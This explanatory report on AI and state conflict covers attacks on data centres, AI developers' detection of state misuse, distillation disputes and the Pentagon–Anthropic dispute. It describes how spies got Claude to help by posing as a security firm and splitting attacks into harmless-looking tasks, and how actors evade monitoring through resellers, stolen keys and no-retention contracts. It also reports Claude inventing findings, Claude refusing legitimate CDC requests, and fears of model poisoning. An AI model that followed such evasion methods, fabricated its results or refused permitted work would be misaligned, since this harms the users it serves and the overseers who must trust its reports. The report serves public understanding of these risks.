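Iran has attacked data centres in this war, and the United States and Israel may have done so too. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

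The damage in the Gulf is relevant to a disagreement about how backups affect the legality of an attack. Greipl and colleagues argue that an attacker may struggle to show a definite military advantage if a network can immediately reroute its traffic. An article in Just Security replies that destroying one centre still brings a definite advantage, but a smaller one that carries less weight against the civilian harm.

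Amazon divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, separate groups of data centres that are supposed to keep working if another zone fails. The March strikes badly damaged two of the UAE's three zones at once, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon said in September it could not recover data held only in one of those zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. An attack can therefore knock out the backups within a country while copies abroad survive. An army that needs its computers nearby would lose more from such an attack than one that only stores files there, which supports Just Security's view in the case of military AI.

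### Separating military from civilian customers

The ICRC advises companies to learn the law, train staff whose work relates to a conflict, and assess the risks to employees and customers. Its main practical recommendation is to separate the services that militaries use from those that civilians use, as far as feasible. The Record reports that the separation can be physical or technical. Mauro Vignati, an ICRC adviser, also wants companies to explain publicly what help they give, so that an enemy is less likely to mistake ordinary security work for participation in hostilities. He told a conference in September 2022 that several companies had not been aware of the problem.

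Software can keep an army's files apart from a bank's on the same machines, which helps against hackers, but a drone that hits the building will destroy both. Protecting the bank's files from physical attack requires keeping them in a separate building. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, so a North Korean cyber attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon that can operate independently of Amazon's civilian ones.

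Separate buildings for military computing are expensive. Cloud computing is cheap largely because customers share machines, so one can use capacity that another doesn't currently need. A site reserved for an army needs spare machines that sit idle except in emergencies. Greipl and colleagues acknowledge that companies may resist the cost and that separation is not always technically possible. Armies may resist separation too. Israel says that large commercial clouds give it computing power and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide.

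Some of the work also has to be done before a war, since Ukraine's hurried move to the cloud shows that there may be little time once one starts. States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, but it is unsettled whether this requires them to use separate clouds for military and civilian purposes. A cheaper compromise would be to keep military computing out of buildings that also serve banks and hospitals.

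Civilian customers can do little about this if their provider won't say whether it has military customers in the same building. They can still keep a copy of their data in another region, unless local law forbids it, as Ukrainian law did for some data before the invasion.

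## How AI developers detect and block state misuse of their models

A security company usually discovers a hacking operation through evidence from the victim, such as a malicious file or an odd login, and then tries to trace it to the people responsible. If the hackers use an AI developer's model, the developer receives the instructions they type and has the model's responses, which may include a list of targets or the text of a phishing email. Sometimes the developer has this material before the hackers have attacked anyone.

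### What the developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station and make it read like the work of local journalists. Unlike the station's listeners, Anthropic could also see employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scoring system that helped the operator decide which staff to dismiss. The company linked the operator to a branch of the Wagner mercenary group that had probably come under the control of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

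An AI developer may detect an attempted intrusion before the target can. A ministry's security staff can find a phishing email once it has arrived, but the developer may see the ministry's name earlier, while the hackers are using the developer's model to prepare the fake login page.

But even a full record of someone's requests may not show who they work for. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products, scan foreign governments' networks and collect documents on military doctrine. That looks like work for an intelligence service, yet most of their hands-on break-ins were against victims in China. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage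 but does not attribute it to a government. The students may have had a state customer, or they may have hoped to find one later, as i-Soon did.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* points out that investigators have long treated sophisticated work as a sign of state involvement. Anthropic now thinks this sign is unreliable, because a single activist with a good AI model can produce work that used to need a team.

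### From the first warning to publication

Developers detect misuse partly with *classifiers*, programs that score requests for signs of harm. They also look for suspicious accounts, such as several that share a payment method or connect through the same proxy. A single request often looks harmless, so the pattern across many requests matters more.

Developers get some leads from outside. The research group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the operator in Bangui. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose activity matched Chinese intelligence priorities and overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts was reportedly registered with an email address also used for phishing. A security company's published findings can therefore lead a developer to an account.

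Investigators then try to find the group's other accounts and work out what it has done. They attribute the activity much as security companies do, but also use account records as evidence.

Like a cloud company, a developer can close an account immediately, but the customer can come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Some of the scientists were at military institutions. The platform's operator regained access within days. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and remove them together, which should make returning harder but won't prevent it.

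The developer also decides whom to warn. Anthropic says it shares information with victims, authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so victims depend on the company's judgement of what they need to know. When a developer names a foreign ministry as a victim, that ministry's government may learn of the espionage operation from the company before it hears from its own agencies.

AI developers publish their findings only after blocking the misuse, if they publish at all. Anthropic detected a Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings in November. By then it had closed the hackers' accounts, so publishing no longer risked alerting them to an ongoing investigation.

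### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers got Claude to help by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked routine on their own. The deception worked until sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

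Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, it handled several operations a second, far faster than a person could. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But people made the most important decisions in those minutes. They chose the targets, approved each move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided what to steal.

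The model was also unreliable. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check its output, and so did Anthropic, because a developer's logs may include reports of successful break-ins that never happened. This may help explain why Anthropic confirmed so few intrusions among about 30 targets.

### The Russian campaign of 2026

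The second case is more clearly connected to a war. A group whose activity fitted earlier reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group also known as APT29, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group also scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

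Some of the 20 targets appeared only in the group's planning. Anthropic found that the group had stolen mail records from at least eight organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, and taken a complete set of development software for a drone's vision system. Claude helped the group work out how the system was built and who supplied its parts.

The hackers automated much of the work between these thefts. When a security product began to recognise one of their programs, AI agents changed the program until the product stopped recognising it. In Ukraine in 2022, attackers had needed time to replace malware once companies blocked it. If attackers can now replace malware as fast as companies write signatures to detect it, those signatures will give much less protection. Anthropic says only that this could happen "at least in theory". It also found that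 the group still relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, which organisations can block without recognising the malware.

Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Microsoft published a report on part of the same campaign in July 2026. Microsoft saw the hackers redirect hotel guests' internet traffic to their own servers and linked them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic and Microsoft had different telemetry, so their agreement is better evidence than either report alone.

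### What OpenAI and Google have reported

OpenAI has published reports like these since early 2024. Many of its cases are less dramatic than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks, and had it polish work reports that discussed how they avoided exposure. A social media company could have found the fake profiles, but it would probably not have seen the reports, which went to the operators' managers.

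OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in better English, and state employees evidently have some of the same needs.

In February 2026, Google described an attempt by customers to copy its Gemini model using 100,000 queries, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints that month.

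### Where the developer's view ends

A developer can't see what hackers do with open-weight models or with a competitor's model, and groups increasingly use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) gives a similar warning about a Chinese influence operator. Each developer may see only one harmless-looking part of such an operation, and although developers can share information, one of them has to become suspicious first.

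Some requests reach the developer's own servers and still escape its attention:

- **No stored records:** Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. The platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 used such a service to hide its users' requests.
- **Resellers:** A company that resells access may mix many customers' requests together, so the developer knows the reseller but not the person behind a request.
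- **Stolen keys:** Programs use an access key, a kind of password, to send requests to a model. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month with keys stolen from other customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers.

The developer also sees only the part of an operation that involves its model. Anthropic needed outside researchers to confirm who was running the radio operation in Bangui, and it relied on public sources to judge how far the material had spread. Much of the planning for that operation had happened before anyone typed a request.

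Because of these gaps, a fall in reported cases might not show whether state hackers had given up on a developer's model or had moved to another model or a better-disguised account.

### How far outsiders can check the reports

Anthropic's 2025 report listed no indicators of compromise, named no victims and gave no evidence for its attribution to the Chinese state, so readers could check little of it. Mandiant's *APT1* had supplied both indicators and evidence for its attribution.

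Anthropic could probably have published at least some of the IP addresses the hackers connected from. One excuse for not publishing other technical evidence is that the hackers mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools, which leave few distinctive traces.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. The report advised security teams to try AI for their own defence and said that Anthropic's investigators had used Claude extensively. A reader could easily conclude that Claude was powerful enough for a foreign intelligence service and that buying it was the best protection. That interest doesn't make the facts wrong, and it is also awkward for a company to admit that its product helped spies break into government agencies.

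The September 2026 report addresses part of this criticism. It describes the operations in much more detail and includes indicators of compromise for several cases, a contrast Martin draws with OpenAI's reports. But neither it nor its predecessor gives overall figures for misuse, and Anthropic says the cases are not typical. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether state misuse is growing or Anthropic is getting better at finding it.

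Anthropic provided something like a base rate for life-science research. It examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversary states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar count for hacking would be more useful than another striking case, because it would show how much ordinary work a developer interrupts to find each spy.

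Demanding too much of AI companies could backfire. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat disruption team and now works at Google, warned that news coverage might blame Claude without noting that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had reported it. He wrote that companies would stop sharing such findings without incentives or a legal requirement. His concern is reasonable, but a legal requirement would have to cover overall numbers as well as individual cases, or companies would still decide which cases the public saw.

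### Shutting out customers by country

Developers also try to deny some states any access to their models. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. The restriction covers ownership as well as location because a rule based only on location would miss a Chinese company's office in Singapore. Anthropic's list of unsupported countries also includes Russia and Iran.

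This rule seems to go further than American export law. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through its programming interface "is not exporting the model". If he is right, Anthropic made its own foreign policy judgement about which countries' companies to refuse.

Enforcement is difficult because users can easily disguise their location online. Commercial services in China, known as "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities or stolen cards and resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of a user in an unsupported country, the company can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

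Anthropic's search for hidden Chinese users has made some of them distrust the company. TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained markers that indicated which users were in China. The Chinese technology company Alibaba, which Anthropic's rules already barred from using its products, put the tool on a list of high-risk software and told its staff to stop using it from 10 July 2026. The ban reportedly covered all of Anthropic's products, according to Tom's Hardware.

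### Giving defenders a head start

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a company repair them or a hacker exploit them. Developers have responded by releasing the most capable hacking models first to defenders they select, which gives those defenders time to find and fix flaws before anyone can buy the same ability.

Anthropic has not released its Mythos models to the general public. One of them completed the 32-step simulated attack in early 2026. Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable, has extra safeguards against hacking. In the cases it reported in September, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards on Mythos work, because so few people can use it.

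Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after its safeguards spoiled their results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because they thought the protections there were weaker. When one company strengthens its safeguards, attackers may therefore just switch to its competitors' models.

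Restricting a model to selected partners also makes those partners targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It did not reach the model, but it stole working access keys from one vendor. A developer that shares a dangerous model with dozens of partners has to rely on the security of every one of them.

A developer that picks defenders must also decide which governments to include. Anthropic's rules exclude the governments of China, Russia and Iran. Other governments need an invitation from the company, within any limits that Washington sets on releases. If a large software company uses early access to repair its products, every ministry that installs the updates benefits, including those in excluded countries. But the updates don't fix software that a government wrote for itself, such as a tax system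 or an army's command network. Only a government with direct access could use the model to test that software, and a government without access could be more vulnerable to a rival that had been invited.

### How distillation became a dispute between states

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The most valuable answers show the stronger model's reasoning.

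Distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Anthropic objects to secret, large-scale copying without permission, usually done through fake accounts.

#### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it could recognise the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected its campaign. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

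On 10 June, before a hearing on AI, Anthropic sent its next accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The committee oversees export controls, which Anthropic wanted to strengthen. Anthropic wrote that operators connected to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, according to Euronext. It also told White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

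In September Anthropic published larger figures and raised the number of accused companies to seven, adding Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Each exchange in the table is a request and Claude's answer.

| When Anthropic reported it | Company | Period covered | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
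| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

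The two Alibaba figures overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are also surprisingly far apart. If the June figure was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the earlier period. This is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million in one day, but it would mean that Alibaba more than tripled its activity while Anthropic was closing its accounts. Anthropic may also have discovered later that some of the earlier requests came from Alibaba, which could explain some or all of the difference.

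The counts don't show how much of the material the companies used for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges.

#### The American government takes up the complaint

By April 2026 the White House had adopted the developers' complaint. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China-based entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Uren was unimpressed by the government's plan and doubted it would frighten Chinese developers.

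On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies and listed the American models that each had targeted. Five were also on Anthropic's list, which included Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. The agencies' advisory also covered campaigns against OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic is no longer the only source for the accusations. However, the advisory is not fully independent, because American developers share their findings with the authorities.

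The agencies wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly notes that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. Beijing may have known that Chinese companies were copying American models without having told them to do so.

The agencies also suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could spoil the copied data without alerting them. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing why, and would find that harder to appeal than a closed account.

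#### The replies from China

Alibaba had not publicly addressed Anthropic's accusation by early July, according to People Matters. Chinese state media responded sooner. The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect its monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation less than three months after the article appeared.

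The Chinese government entered the dispute after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July and Washington threatened investigations and sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is common among developers in both countries, which would matter more if the denial were false.

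The ministry replied more sharply to the September advisory, accusing Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' profits and saying that American companies distil Chinese models too. That comparison overlooks the fact that Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, while Anthropic accuses them of using false identities to get something it had refused to sell them.

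China's Ministry of Commerce had a better argument about the refusal to serve Chinese companies. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), described broad geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements as unfair terms. A Chinese company can't lawfully become an Anthropic customer at any price. The restriction is therefore a legitimate subject for talks between the two governments, though it doesn't excuse the use of stolen credit cards. The ministry offered such talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

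#### Government data that reached Anthropic by accident

The forwarded requests also exposed government data to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu. Moonshot passed the request to Claude. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, including working passwords for a government database. It also forwarded the work of engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force.

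These users had apparently chosen Chinese models and had no reason to think their data would reach the United States. Anthropic had barred Chinese and Russian customers from its service, but Chinese companies had connected some of them anyway.

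## How governments and AI developers contest control of frontier models

AI developers decide which foreign customers to refuse. Until 2026, they also largely decided for themselves what customers could do with their models and when to release new ones. The US government then challenged their control over both. It punished Anthropic for limiting the military's use of Claude, held back new models developed by two companies and, in December, reportedly asked two developers to pause some of their research.

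### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic made a version for them, Claude Gov, under looser terms than it offers other customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

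The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

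On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, it might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

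Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced a *supply-chain risk designation*, a finding that a supplier could endanger government systems, which restricts use of that supplier. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

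OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The deal shows how little one developer's refusal can achieve when the Pentagon has other suppliers.

### The government's case

The administration's main argument was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to a restriction. An officer facing a missile attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Voters can also remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but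 they have no say over Anthropic's terms of service.

Michael also doubted that Anthropic would refrain from interfering in operations it disliked. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

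The government's lawyers also told the San Francisco court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. A developer could train a new version to refuse certain tasks, and the military might discover this only when it needed the model. Something similar had already happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a soldier may not have time to wait for a fix.

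The Pentagon had also let itself become dependent on Anthropic. According to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again. Putting a model onto classified systems takes much more work than buying a subscription, so the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude if Anthropic changed its mind.

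Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed it could do, but a weaker reason to declare the existing supplier a danger to national security.

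### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic can examine most customers' requests, which is how it catches state-linked groups, but it cannot see the Pentagon's. Once it has supplied the Pentagon with a finished copy of the model, it cannot change that copy or switch it off, whereas SpaceX could cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The contract limited the use of Claude for surveillance and weapons, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those limits.

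The government gradually conceded much of this. On 17 March Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a harmful tendency into a future version of Claude.

Anthropic could also point to the government's own behaviour. The Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, when the disputed restrictions were already in place. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the NSA reportedly began using it.

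None of this proves that the government's fear was insincere, since an official may want an excellent product and still distrust the company that makes it. But it is hard to believe that Michael expected sabotage from a company he was about to sign a contract with.

### Why two laws gave two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and each sent the dispute to a different court.

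| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law from the 2011 budget year | A 2018 law on government purchasing |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions to or "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
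| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: the court blocks the designation | 8 April 2026: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Full ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In March Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court issued an injunction that stopped the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's announcements or the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means. Two weeks later, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label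 as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

In her August ruling, Lin wrote that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which is the opposite of openly refusing a contract term. She also found serious faults in the procedure. The whole justification was a four-page memo, which Michael finished one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the man negotiating the contract. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he had not discussed any. The government admitted that no law allowed his order that contractors break off all business with Anthropic.

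The D.C. Circuit applied a more broadly worded 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it covers anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and though it may have "noble intentions", the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote switch did not help the company, because the Pentagon will always need newer models. Katsas also worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

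The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so most of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws. The rulings also differed on procedure. Lin held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted. The D.C. Circuit considered any such error harmless because the Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March and then considered and rejected Anthropic's reply.

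The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's "ideology" and went far beyond military systems. But the government's case in both courts included Michael's memo, in which he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence of retaliation.

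The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions and should therefore mean something similarly deceptive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" and left the judgement to the secretary. But under this reading, nearly all developers would meet the definition, because they generally train their models to refuse some requests, and the secretary would choose which developers to exclude. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

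### The position in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law has been in effect since it was issued. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work on sensitive systems but can use it for other customers. Lin's ruling blocks the other designation and Trump's order to the rest of the government, so civilian agencies may still buy from Anthropic.

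On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Appeals in both courts could last for years.

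A label can lead companies to give up more business than the law requires, as unclear sanctions also do. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

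*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that other contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. Some may accept whatever the Pentagon asks, while others may stay away from military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers when it wants more.

### Holding back new models

A government that refuses to buy a model limits its own use of it and perhaps its contractors' use, but everyone else can still buy it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the administration also gained influence over whether developers could release their models.

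In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to work together on software flaws. It expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute giving him that power.

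The administration then turned to export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

Export controls usually apply to goods and technology that leave the country, but they can also apply inside it, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a *deemed export*. According to an article in the Harvard Law Review, this rule fits AI models poorly. A foreign user might someday get controlled information from Claude, but Claude doesn't produce the answer until someone asks for it, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The government could instead have put the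 models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered a model's parameters came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025.

OpenAI came under pressure two weeks after Anthropic. On 26 June it confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration apparently needed no formal order; OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market.

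The government had reason for concern, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as soon as it is on sale, and officials may know about weaknesses in power grids or military systems that a developer does not. Congress could take years to pass a law. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubted that Amodei had in mind "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

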